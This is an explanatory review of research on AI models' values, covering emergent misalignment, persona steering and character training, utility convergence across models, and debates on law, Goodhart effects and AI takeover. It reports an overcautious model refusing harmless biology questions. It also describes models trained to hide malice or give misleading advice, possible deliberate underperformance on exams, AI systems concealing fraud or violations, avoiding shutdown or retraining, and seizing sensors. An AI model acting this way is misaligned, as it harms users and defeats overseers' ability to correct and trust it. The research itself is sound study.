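Researchers can ask a model what it values, offer it many choices and look for a pattern, or put it in a situation where acting on a value requires giving something up. Each method can mislead. For example, a swindler would surely claim on a questionnaire to value honesty, and a language model could do the same, because it learns from its training text which answers people approve of.

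A consistent pattern of choices is harder to produce by accident, but an actor who has studied Scrooge could make a thousand consistent choices in character and still be generous himself. Choices also depend on beliefs. A model that prefers a carbon tax to a subsidy may care more about the climate, or it may just expect the tax to work better.

Behaviour under pressure comes closest to what we want to know, but researchers can test only the pressures they think of. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that went through harmful training and then corrective training. It gave almost no harmful answers in a standard test, but it still gave a substantial number on two of the eight questions when its instructions resembled those in the harmful training.

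Many comparisons of models use surveys, because surveys are cheap to run and people have already answered them. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how stable models' answers are. They gave five models, each from a different developer, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. Then they reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its words. These changes don't affect what a question means, but they often moved a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

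The models also judged 600 pairs of cover letters for technology jobs. The letters in each pair had the same content but differed in tone. For example, one might be individualist and the other collectivist. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of six cultural dimensions. Asking a model to answer as a job applicant or career coach instead of a hiring manager also changed preferences on three dimensions, though not the same three.

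People's answers depend on format too, and Khan and colleagues borrowed several of their format changes from research on human surveys. The woman who supports the congestion charge might rate fairness differently after explaining herself and still vote the same way. Unstable answers therefore don't prove that a model has no values, but they mean that a small difference between two models on one questionnaire is very weak evidence that their values differ.

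### Giving one model different characters

One pair of models with similar knowledge but different values would be enough to support the weakest version of the analogy with human disagreement. The easiest way to make such a pair is to train two copies of one model differently.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues took models that already behaved as assistants and trained them further on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. Giordani (2025) recounts in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that the models then gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a coding version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intended.

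Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on flawed code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. In that comparison, the assistant's replies were identical word for word, and only the requests differed. Both copies of the model practised writing the same code, so they probably learned much the same things about programming. The difference in their later behaviour must come from what the requests implied about the assistant, which was helping a teacher in one case and putting a security hole in an unsuspecting customer's program in the other. This fits the persona account, in which a model becomes more like the kind of character who would have given the answers it was trained on.

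Another explanation, proposed by Giordani, is that the training wears away the model's earlier post-training and lets the base model's behaviour return. He compared the base, assistant and misaligned versions of Qwen on a reply in which a model wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it. The assistant version gave this reply a very low probability, while the other two gave it much higher probabilities that were similar to each other. After the words "I wish I could", the assistant version strongly favoured continuations like "help", while the other two spread their predictions more widely, including to words like "control" and "erase".

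This similarity may mean less than it seems to. The base model may treat the reply as plausible only because it has no information about who is speaking. A model that had learned to play a villain would also treat it as plausible, so the two explanations predict much the same result. Under either explanation, a modest amount of training greatly changed the model's apparent goals without teaching it anything new about people or the world.

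The starting model still affects the outcome. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that after narrow training, models were more misaligned on some test questions than on others. A model's internal activity on a question before this training helped predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards.

### Adjusting a trait directly

Researchers can also change a model's character without retraining it. Chen and colleagues introduced a method in 2025 that represents a trait, such as a tendency to flatter, as a direction in the model's internal activity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, explains how it works. Starting from a description of the trait in ordinary language, the method collects the model's activity when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. The persona vector is the difference between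 the two averages:

v = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it).

Adding a multiple of the persona vector v to the model's activity while it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Suppose a model had only two artificial neurons, with average activity of (3, 1) when it flatters and (1, 1) when it doesn't. The persona vector is the difference, (2, 0). Adding half of it to (1, 1) gives (2, 1), which is halfway between the two averages. Developers can also track activity along this vector during further training to see whether a model is picking up an unwanted trait.

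According to *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), Chen and colleagues found that the more strongly they steered a model towards a trait such as flattery, the worse it did on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. This might suggest that character and knowledge aren't entirely separate. But strong steering can also make a model's writing incoherent. In one example, a model steered towards sarcasm answered a question about vaccines with a long string of hyphenated words in capital letters. So we can't tell from the exam results whether the trait itself conflicts with knowledge or the method is crude.

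Maiya and colleagues changed models' character through training instead. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one, and a "misaligned" one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. Another model wrote answers in each character, and the researchers trained three small open models (versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma) to prefer those answers to their own. Each model then wrote about its new character and held conversations with itself, and the researchers used those texts for further training.

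To avoid relying on what the models said about themselves, the researchers repeatedly offered each model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing which. A judge model then guessed from the reply which trait the model had chosen. After 25,000 replies, each of about 150 traits had a chess-style rating. The loving character increased gentle traits and reduced arrogant ones, while the misaligned character did roughly the opposite.

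They also tested three of the characters on five standard exams before and after training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU.

| Model | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |

"Flourishing" is a candid character that puts the good of humanity first. Each score has a standard error of more than three points, so only the drop for the misaligned Llama is clearly larger than chance would explain. The misaligned characters also did worse on other exams, and lost between 8 and 19 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid common misconceptions. But one of the statements used to train the misaligned character encourages plausible but misleading advice, and it's hard to tell from an exam whether a model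 doesn't know the answer or is getting it wrong on purpose.

The two versions of Qwen, one loving and one misaligned, are probably the closest match. They scored within a point of each other on MMLU, although the misaligned one did worse on all four other exams.

It is less clear that these characters have different final values. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and casual versions of Llama all declined to help and differed mainly in tone. The new characters did persist. In one test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation and the retrained model wrote the second, and a classifier could still usually tell which character had written the second. But persistence doesn't show that a trait is a value, since a person's accent persists too. The misaligned character is a better candidate for having different final values, because it differs from the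 others in whether it leaves the user better or worse off.

### What changes inside the network?

If post-training changes a model's character but leaves its knowledge largely unchanged, a base model and the assistant built from it should share most of their internal features, which are directions in a network's activity that stand for concepts. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined this in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

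They used a tool called a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary of features for both models. Each feature has one direction in the base model and another in the chat model. The length of a direction indicates how much that model uses the feature, so researchers can compare the lengths with

Δ = ½ × [1 + (L_chat − L_base) / max(L_chat, L_base)].

If a feature has a length of 2 in both models, Δ is 0.5 and the feature counts as shared. If its length is 2 in the chat model and 0 in the base model, Δ is 1 and it counts as chat-only.

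The original version of this tool found 3,176 chat-only features, but most of them turned out not to be specific to the chat model. The count is therefore not good evidence that post-training taught the model thousands of new concepts. The tool's training favors small lengths, so it sometimes shrinks a feature to zero in the base model even though the base model uses it a little. It can also list a shared concept twice, once for each model.

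Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features that were probably the same feature listed twice, once as chat-only and once as base-only. The two features in each pair pointed in nearly the same direction, but in about 60% of the pairs they were active mostly in different contexts. The two models apparently encoded some concepts in the same way but used them in different contexts.

An improved crosscoder found features that really were specific to the chat model, and they mostly represent concepts about being an assistant rather than about how the world works. Several were about refusing requests, and one responded to false claims by the user. Another responded strongly to "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?" About 40% of the features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's.

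The researchers also tested whether these features affect what the model writes. They fed the base model's activity into the later layers of the chat model, added chat features, and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the real chat model's. Using all the features in the dictionary closed 78% of the gap for the first few words of a reply, but only 59% over whole replies, so the dictionary is missing much of what makes the chat model different.

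The method can't show whether a chat-specific feature is a new concept or an old one that has become active in new situations. The main experiment also covered only one middle layer of a small model. More fundamentally, a change in values may not need any new features. The two neighbours could share every concept and differ only in how much weight they give each one, and counting features would not reveal that difference.

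### Do more capable models want the same things?

The evidence so far suggests that models with much the same knowledge can have different characters, but researchers created those differences on purpose. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied models as developers had released them and found that more capable models had more similar preferences.

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked it to reply "A" or "B" to indicate which it preferred. They usually repeated each question ten times and swapped the order of the options. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a program chose which pairs to ask about, favouring those where the model's preference was still uncertain.

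They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. Because models don't always give the same answer, each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 1.0, ten dollars has 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.18. The difference is 0.6 and the square root is also 0.6, so the model should choose the kayak with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time. The researchers picked the averages and variances that best fitted all of a model's answers.

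The utilities explained larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. For the largest models, less than 1% of the sets of three options that the researchers checked produced circular preferences, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot, and a parrot to a kayak. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their own highest utility more than 60% of the time.

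To compare two models, the researchers treated each one's 500 utilities as an arrow and calculated the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Suppose three models each assign utilities to three outcomes. A model with utilities of (1, 0, −1) and another with (2, 0, −2) have a similarity of 1, because they rank the outcomes in the same order and their utilities are proportional. A third model with utilities of (1, −1, 0) has a similarity of 0.5 with either of them. In the real data, pairs of models with high MMLU scores were more similar than pairs with low ones. Utilities also varied less among models with neighbouring scores as those scores rose.

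For scale, the same method gave a correlation of 0.98 between a language model's simulations of Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, and 0.13 between its simulations of Sanders and Donald Trump.

### Reasons to doubt the convergence

Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues object that the model was forced to choose between two options. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same countries with and without a "no preference" option. The model favoured some countries over others when it had to choose, but picked "no preference" for every pair when that option was available.

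"No preference" could simply be the polite answer. Many people would say that all lives matter equally and then give more to a disaster appeal in a country they like. Mazeika and colleagues also have a partial answer, since they noticed that models often express indifference by always picking "A" or always picking "B". Swapping the order turns these answers into an even split, and the fitted utilities then predict the models' choices better. But the experiment with a neutral option still shows that a small change in the question can remove a striking result. It casts doubt on specific preferences more than on the convergence, which it didn't test.

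Random error is a bigger problem for the convergence. Weaker models answer less consistently, and noise makes any two sets of utilities look less alike. Roughly speaking,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of model 1 × reliability of model 2),

where reliability is the correlation a model would have with itself if the researchers repeated the whole experiment. Suppose the true correlation between any two models is 0.8. Two weak models with reliabilities of 0.5 would appear to correlate at 0.4, and two strong ones with reliabilities of 0.95 would appear to correlate at 0.76. The models' values would seem to converge even though only their consistency had improved. The finding that larger models contradict themselves less makes this a serious possibility. Researchers could check by estimating each model's reliability and correcting for it.

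How similar models' utilities look also depends on which outcomes are compared. One of the 500 is an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth, and any model that understands the words will rank it below getting a kayak. If a weak model sometimes fails to understand them, its utilities will move closer to those of other models as its comprehension improves. People would also agree about the asteroid, yet still disagree about a congestion charge. Models could likewise have very similar utilities across a very mixed list and still disagree over hard cases.

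This may also explain why Mazeika and colleagues found GPT-4o's preferences stable across seven languages and several phrasings of the question, while Khan and colleagues found survey answers so unstable. A small shift in each answer can change a result on a four-point scale without reversing a model's preference between two outcomes it values very differently.

Some outcomes are also odd to ask a language model about, because it has no use for a horse or a furnished apartment in New York. If it prefers the apartment, it is probably answering as a person would. More capable models may agree partly because they are better at predicting what people would choose.

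### Where models from different developers disagree

*Knowing But Not Doing* found almost perfect agreement between leading models on everyday dilemmas. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for disagreement instead. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs.

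Twelve models answered: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. Another model scored how far each answer favoured each of the two values, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly in favour). The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the twelve scores. Their threshold for high disagreement was 1.5, which is the standard deviation when six answers score 5 and six score 2.

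Of about 300,000 requests, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and more than 70,000 did so among most of the models. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, Gemini stressed emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. Priorities were more mixed on social equity and business effectiveness.

These results are compatible with the agreement on everyday dilemmas, because Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to be difficult. The figures therefore don't measure how often models disagree in ordinary use. Two doctors might agree about nearly every patient and still disagree about most of the cases that reach an ethics committee. The results also fit the expectation that AI models differ most where training has given them the least guidance.

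Models from the same developer also disagreed with each other. When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one OpenAI model stressed fairness to people with low incomes, while another stressed what the market would bear. Two people could disagree in the same way. The models differed even though OpenAI publishes a single specification, a document that sets out how its models should behave.

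Some of these disagreements come from the specification itself. It requires models to assume that users have good intentions and also to withhold dangerous information, and a request about risky research can make it impossible to do both. All five OpenAI models fell short of the specification on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests and on 5.1% of requests where they disagreed strongly. An employee given contradictory instructions might follow one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without changing her values. The models that judged the answers also disagreed about what the specification required, with any two agreeing only 68–77% of the time.

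Other differences have even less to do with values. Claude 4 Opus refused some harmless questions about biology that Claude 4 Sonnet answered, including a request for a study plan in synthetic biology. The researchers attribute this mainly to a separate filter that Anthropic had attached to Opus.

### Data, training or capability?

If more capable models do have more similar preferences, even after correcting for noise, the cause could be overlapping training text, as Mazeika and colleagues suggest. It could also be similar post-training, or capability itself, if understanding the world better leads a model towards certain values. Only the last explanation would threaten the argument from human disagreement.

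Their data can't separate the three. Most of their experiments draw on a list of 33 models, all of them post-trained chat models and 23 of them Llama or Qwen models. More capable models also tend to be newer, so they may have had more thorough post-training as well as more training text.

There is some evidence that post-training strongly affects models' values. The trait rankings of Maiya and colleagues' three models had an average correlation of 0.44 before character training and 0.87 after all three had trained on the loving character. The models came from different developers and base models, and their capabilities hardly changed, so similar post-training was enough to make their rankings converge. However, the experiment used a single teacher for all three models, and that teacher also judged the replies, which may have exaggerated the effect.

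Mazeika and colleagues also changed a model's preferences directly. They trained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. When simulating politicians, a single Llama model produced preferences as different as those of Sanders and Trump, even though its training data and ability were the same each time. The convergence among released models may therefore be limited to the default assistant's preferences and not extend to all the preferences the models could have.

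Shared data could still influence models' values, despite the example of the simulated politicians. It might be easy to post-train a model to be a loving assistant, because human writing contains so many kind people, and much harder to train one devoted to counting grains of sand.

A better experiment would vary all three factors separately, so that each explanation predicts a different pattern of results. Researchers would train a small and a large base model on each of two large collections of text with no documents in common. They would then train one copy of each base model towards a character that puts personal liberty first and another towards one that puts social equality first, making eight assistants. After checking that assistants of the same size did equally well on exams, the researchers would compare the assistants' choices on hard cases, giving the options in both orders and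 allowing a neutral answer.

| Pair of large assistants | If shared data explains convergence | If post-training explains it | If capability explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text, different characters | Similar values | Different values | Similar values |
| Different text, same character | Different values | Similar values | Similar values |
| Different text, different characters | Different values | Different values | Similar values |

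Including the small assistants would show whether any similarity grows with capability. It would also test whether more capable models are simply better at learning whatever character their developers choose. If they are, the large liberty-loving and equality-loving assistants would differ more from each other than the small ones would, while models whose developers chose the same character would become more alike as capability increased.

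The experiment would be expensive, and the two collections of text would be hard to make different because people everywhere write about love, money and death. Removing all moral discussion from one collection would also remove much of what a model needs to predict what people do, so the assistants would no longer have the same knowledge. A result on small models might not hold for larger ones. Still, if large assistants trained on different texts and given different characters came to agree on hard cases, that would be strong evidence that understanding the world leads models toward similar values.

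## Does peaceful disagreement among people give reason for confidence about AI?

Nobody knows yet whether capable AI models will come to agree on hard cases, but people have never needed such agreement to live together. The two neighbours vote on opposite sides and still take in each other's parcels. The man will pay the charge if it passes, and the woman won't block the road if it fails. Both buy bread from a baker whose religion neither shares. If people with different values can trade, obey laws and cooperate, perhaps people and AI systems can too.

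### Law before values

The economist Robin Hanson argues for this view in *Prefer law to values*. He asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. Few would check the World Values Survey results for the people there. They would want a place where they knew and liked some of the people, where their skills were in demand and goods were cheap, and where they didn't have to fear robbery or murder. Retirees would care less about the demand for their skills, but just as much about safety.

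Hanson thinks we should choose our future robots (his term for AI systems of all kinds) in the same way. While they are about as capable as people, we should want productive partners who obey the law. Once they are vastly more capable, we will be like retired people, who have little to sell but own some property they can live on. If the robots keep the peace with us using the same law they use among themselves, he expects our property to buy us a comfortable life. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that trade, contracts, law and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act differently, and who need only be similar enough to use these methods.

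One commenter asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips, and argued that fair markets have existed only where people stopped the powerful from cheating. Another pointed out that if developers can make an AI system value obeying the law, they can presumably give it other values too. The second objection is a good one, because developers who can't control a system's values can't count on it to respect the law for its own sake, and the law would have to work by making crime unprofitable.

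*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson, considers when crime would benefit the criminal. At first glance, a stronger party gains by taking someone's property if the property is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever the owner would have produced with it. Suppose a woman's land is worth 100 to an AI system, stealing it would cost 30, and trading with her would bring the system 50. The system would gain 70 by stealing, so it steals. If the law raises the cost of theft to 60, the system would gain only 40 by stealing, so it trades. But if machines can do her work so cheaply that trading with her brings in only 5, the law has to raise the cost of theft above 95 to protect her.

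Hanson hopes that AI systems would need property law to deal with each other and wouldn't want to weaken it by robbing us. But a legal system can protect some parties and exclude others, as in slave-owning societies that enforced contracts between owners and gave slaves little or no protection. Carlsmith similarly argues that Hanson assumes too readily that laws against killing and dispossessing people will still work if AI systems hold most of the hard power. He also thinks Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that developers will train AI systems to fit into our economy to the claim that the systems will have roughly human values.

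Even if law is enough for peace, values could greatly affect how well people live. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* distinguishes two ways of sharing a value. If two people each want pleasure for themselves, neither has a reason to help the other. An AI system that wanted us to have pleasure would be far better for us than one that only traded with us.

### Would AI values be close enough?

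The comparison is also more reassuring if AI values differ only slightly from ours. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that they might. ("X-risk" means existential risk, such as human extinction.) She points out that people would probably still differ somewhat after any amount of reflection, so human values form a region rather than a point. If an AI system's values fell inside that region, a future it shaped should be no worse for us, on average, than one shaped by other people. Incentives can also keep a larger region of values in check, since even particularly evil people mostly behave when it is in their interest. Grace expects this larger region to be smaller for advanced AI than for people, but thinks it would still exist.

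She also thinks training could bring an AI system's values close to ours, and that more data would bring them closer. Her main exception is a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the values its developers want, because its real values could be almost anything.

Yudkowsky has argued that human value is fragile, meaning that a future missing one part of it, such as our dislike of boredom, could be worthless. Grace replies that a drawing of a face also looks wrong without a nose, but only a child drawing from memory would leave the nose out, and image generators almost never do. She thinks an AI system that learns what people value from many examples will make small errors throughout rather than leave out a whole part.

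In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) accept that some small differences are harmless. Suppose the neighbours score every possible city out of 100, and their scores for the same city never differ by more than 3 points. If the man builds his favourite city, the woman's score for it is at most 3 points below his. His score for it is at least as high as his score for her favourite, which is at most 3 points below her own score for that city. So she scores his city at most 6 points below her favourite. In general, if two scores never differ by more than ε, the best option by one score is at most 2ε below the best option by the other, when both are measured by the second score.

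But this guarantee requires the scores to be close for every option. Jenner and Treutlein worry about AI systems whose values match ours in ordinary situations but are badly wrong in a few others. Their main example is a system that takes over all the sensors people rely on, so that everything looks fine when it isn't. A system trained to produce what looks good to people will score this outcome highly. They make a similar argument about faces. An image generator only has to imitate typical faces, but the image that a face detector scores highest isn't a face. Developers who want an AI system to do better than any human example are asking for something more like that highest-scoring image.

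Jenner and Treutlein consider disagreements among people mostly harmless, because presumably everyone would object to the hacked sensors if they knew about them. That seems right for most people, but some philosophers would be content with a life of pleasant illusions.

### Would other people's values be ruinous too?

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) asks what follows if small differences in values are ruinous. He uses "atheism" to mean mistrust of both nature and intelligence as such, and explores how far that mistrust might extend.

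The reasoning starts from the claim that if a powerful agent optimises hard for slightly wrong values, the result will be close to worthless. The closest thing Carlsmith has seen to a formal argument for this is extremal Goodhart, in which two measures that agree on ordinary cases diverge when someone pushes one of them to an extreme. That argument isn't specific to AI and doesn't require any minimum difference between the two sets of values, so it should also apply to two people.

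People differ in the ways that Yudkowsky considers ruinous. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with a future that repeated one perfect experience forever, or one in which people had wonderful experiences inside machines and no contact with reality. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through a city center and end on opposite sides of the map.

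People might converge on the same values if they thought for long enough, but Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical claim that nobody has yet defended. Without it, a person who accepts the reasoning should regard almost everyone else as a "paperclipper", whose ideal future they would find as worthless as a universe of paperclips. They should trust only their present self to rule the universe, because even reading a book or falling in love might change their values slightly.

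Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky holds this view. Carlsmith considers its assumptions questionable in many ways, and says its defenders would have to explain much more about when and why the two sets of values diverge. He thinks many people with unlimited power would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. He also suggests that we should be wary of judging anyone, human or AI, by what they would do as dictator of the universe.

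The essay creates a problem for anyone who fears AI because they think any difference in values is ruinous. They must either fear other people for the same reason or explain why human differences are less dangerous. The essay doesn't show that other people's values are ruinous. Shared drives may partly explain why human differences are less dangerous, but then the case for fearing AI depends on which differences matter and how large they are.

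### What happens at the extremes?

A simple calculation shows that a difference in values doesn't have to be ruinous even when someone searches very hard for the best option. Suppose the neighbours score a large number of plans for their city. Each neighbour's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two sets of scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9. If the woman gives a plan a score of x, the man's score for it is on average

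E(his score | her score = x) = 0.9x.

The plan she scores highest out of a million will be about 4.9 standard deviations above average by her scores, and so about 4.4 above average by his.

| Number of plans | Her score for her favourite | His average score for the same plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| 1 billion | 6.1 | 5.5 |

He would have got 4.9 if he had chosen for himself, so he gets about a tenth less when she chooses from a million plans. The more plans she searches, the better he does. His score for a given plan varies around the average in the formula with a standard deviation of only about 0.44, so her favourite has practically no chance of being a bad plan for him.

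*Embedded Agency* (2019) follows Manheim and Garrabrant in calling this kind of loss regressional Goodhart. It arises whenever a correlation is imperfect. In extremal Goodhart, strong optimisation leads to options unlike the ordinary ones, and the old correlation may not hold for them. The catastrophic version of the argument depends on extremal Goodhart.

Suppose one plan in 100,000 would put everyone in machines that give them pleasant experiences. Nobody would have asthma or be poor. The woman scores these plans 10, and the man scores them −10 because he thinks nobody in the machines would be living a real life. These plans are so rare that the overall correlation between their scores falls only from 0.900 to 0.898. If the woman chooses from 1,000 plans, there is a 1% chance that they include one of these. A million plans would include about ten, and her favourite would almost certainly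 be one of them.

Even a high correlation between two neighbours' ordinary choices can't rule out a disaster in extreme cases. For example, their votes on a congestion charge can't show whether either of them values contact with reality, because people keep that contact whether or not the charge passes.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied mathematically when such failures occur. In their model, someone maximises a measure M that equals the true goal G plus a discrepancy ξ:

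M = G + ξ.

If the discrepancy between the measure M and the goal G follows a bell curve, the correlation between M and G among the top-scoring options falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. If very large discrepancies are more common than a bell curve allows, the top options may score highly mainly because of the discrepancy. Pushing M higher then stops helping, and it can do harm if the discrepancy has a heavier tail than the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that with such discrepancies and a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. Choosing safely from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

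These results assume that the size of the discrepancy is unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and found that doing so makes no real difference when extreme values of both the goal and the discrepancy are rare. They also found a case in which over-optimisation occurs when extreme discrepancies are common. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies this line of research to AI training, where the objective is at best a stand-in for what people want.

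We can't tell from the mathematics which case applies to human values or to an AI system's values. The correlation is most likely to fail when an agent can choose among very unusual options, wants as much as possible of something, and has few other concerns. It is less likely to fail when an agent is satisfied with a modest amount; for example, a system that wants exactly one paperclip may do no harm.

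Caring about other people also helps. If the woman adds a little over a third of the man's score to her own before choosing, she no longer prefers the machines. With a weight of 0.4, they are worth 10 − 4 = 6 to her, while her favourite ordinary plan is worth about 4.9 + 0.4 × 4.4 = 6.7. She can disagree with him about the value of real life and still choose the ordinary plan, as long as she cares enough about what he wants.

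### Obedient AI and powerful people

People could face this problem even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (written mainly by Grace) describes a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. If they had far more power, the utilitarian might replace people with efficient systems for producing pleasure, while the Christian might devote most of the world's resources to glorifying God. Each would see the other's future as a radical loss. If AI gives some people or groups enough power to bring about the future they prefer, the result could be catastrophic by most other people's standards.

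The page's only counterargument is that people might largely agree after long reflection. But a person with that much power might act without reflecting. It is also unclear how many people want anything so extreme. Most Christians who give to food banks have no plans for the galaxies, and many would think it wrong to impose such plans on others.

If people with different values live in peace partly because none of them can remake the world, their peace is poor evidence about what would happen if one of them could. This makes it harder to use peaceful disagreement among people as a reason for confidence about AI.

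### Do people cooperate out of self-interest?

In a discussion under Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett and Steve Byrnes debated what keeps people cooperating now. Barnett agreed that people would probably fare badly if every powerful agent were indifferent to them. But he rejected the stronger claim that adding powerful agents with different values always makes things worse for us. If it did, population growth would be bad for us too, because each new person has different values and reduces everyone else's share of power. Barnett doubted that he would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. He also doubted that he would be worse off in a world of 80 billion agents of human-level ability, 90% of them AI systems, unless those systems were warlike, cut off from our culture or inclined to unite against us.

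Byrnes replied that Barnett was overlooking how much people's concerns overlap. For example, almost nobody wants to remove oxygen from the atmosphere. Most people also care about one another for their own sake. A few people, perhaps 1%, cooperate only when it benefits them, and will lie or betray someone as soon as that serves them better. Byrnes thought that even 1% does a lot of damage, and he shuddered to imagine a world in which 90% of people were like that.

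Barnett thought people were mostly selfish, at least towards strangers, and that society worked anyway. He quoted Adam Smith's remark that we get our dinner from the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker. If people became completely selfish, charitable giving might fall from 3% of the economy to nothing, but they would still trade and want laws against theft and murder. Fraud is usually a bad idea even for a selfish person, because people who get caught lose the trust of everyone they might deal with later.

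Byrnes agreed that bakers want money. But employers, colleagues and business partners also rely on one another to behave decently when nobody is watching. Scams work because most people are honest enough that trusting them usually makes sense.

They disagreed most about what people do when they expect to get away with it. Suppose a completely selfish trader will gain 1,000 by cheating if no one catches him, but will instead lose 5,000 if someone does. Cheating pays on average if the chance of getting caught is below one in six. If he expects a 30% chance, he will behave as well as an honest trader, and Barnett's account is enough. If he expects a 5% chance, he will cheat, and only some concern for others or a sense of principle would stop a trader in his position. AI systems that are better at hiding fraud than people are at finding it would often face a similarly low chance of getting caught.

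Barnett's comparison with population growth also depends on what new people are like. They start as helpless children, grow up among us and have roughly our abilities. Barnett limited his claim to present conditions, in which he expects a larger population to make most people richer. He would choose an America with the values of the 1950s and four times the income per person over the America of the 2020s. Another participant objected that over a very long future, slower growth might eventually bring the same wealth and leave his values with a larger share of the world.

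### Which conditions would carry over to AI?

People live together peacefully under certain conditions, some of which are more likely to hold for AI than others. One condition is that people have roughly similar power. Even a very strong or clever person has to sleep, and a few ordinary people together can usually stop him. Peace is less secure when power is very unequal. For example, the Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, though they soon had many local allies.

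Grace points out that intelligence alone often brings little power. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day getting a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from across the ocean. An AI system only somewhat cleverer than a person would also depend on what society allowed it to do. She adds that controlling the universe would help her find a good romance, but that gaining control would be so hard that the idea is laughable. She accepts that takeover would be easier for an AI system and says the question is how much easier. Her argument is strongest for a system with roughly human abilities, and weaker if many such systems work together or become far more capable than people.

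AI systems share only some human needs. Everyone needs clean air and food, so even bitter enemies have reasons to protect them. An AI system needs electricity, chips and cooling, and could run without a breathable atmosphere. At present it also needs people to maintain power stations and factories, which gives even a selfish system a reason to keep those people alive. That reason would disappear if machines could do the work.

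It is harder to say whether mutual concern would carry over to AI. An agent can understand people without caring about them, as the swindler does. If training does produce real concern, AI systems might be better to live alongside than many people, but a system that only seemed kind would pass many of the same tests as one that cared.

Enforceable rules would help even without such concern, provided that people could detect violations and impose a penalty that mattered to the system. Fines and prison work on people because they want money and freedom. Developers can shut a model down or retrain it, and a model that wanted to keep its present goals would have a reason to avoid both, but also a reason to hide its violations. Rules can restrain powerful bodies whose goals differ from ours, as they do with corporations, and Grace argues that the usual case for fearing AI would wrongly imply that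 corporations threaten human survival. Jenner and Treutlein reply that a corporation consists of relatively few people who coordinate imperfectly, so it has no clear way to become more powerful than the rest of humanity. AI systems might not have these limits.

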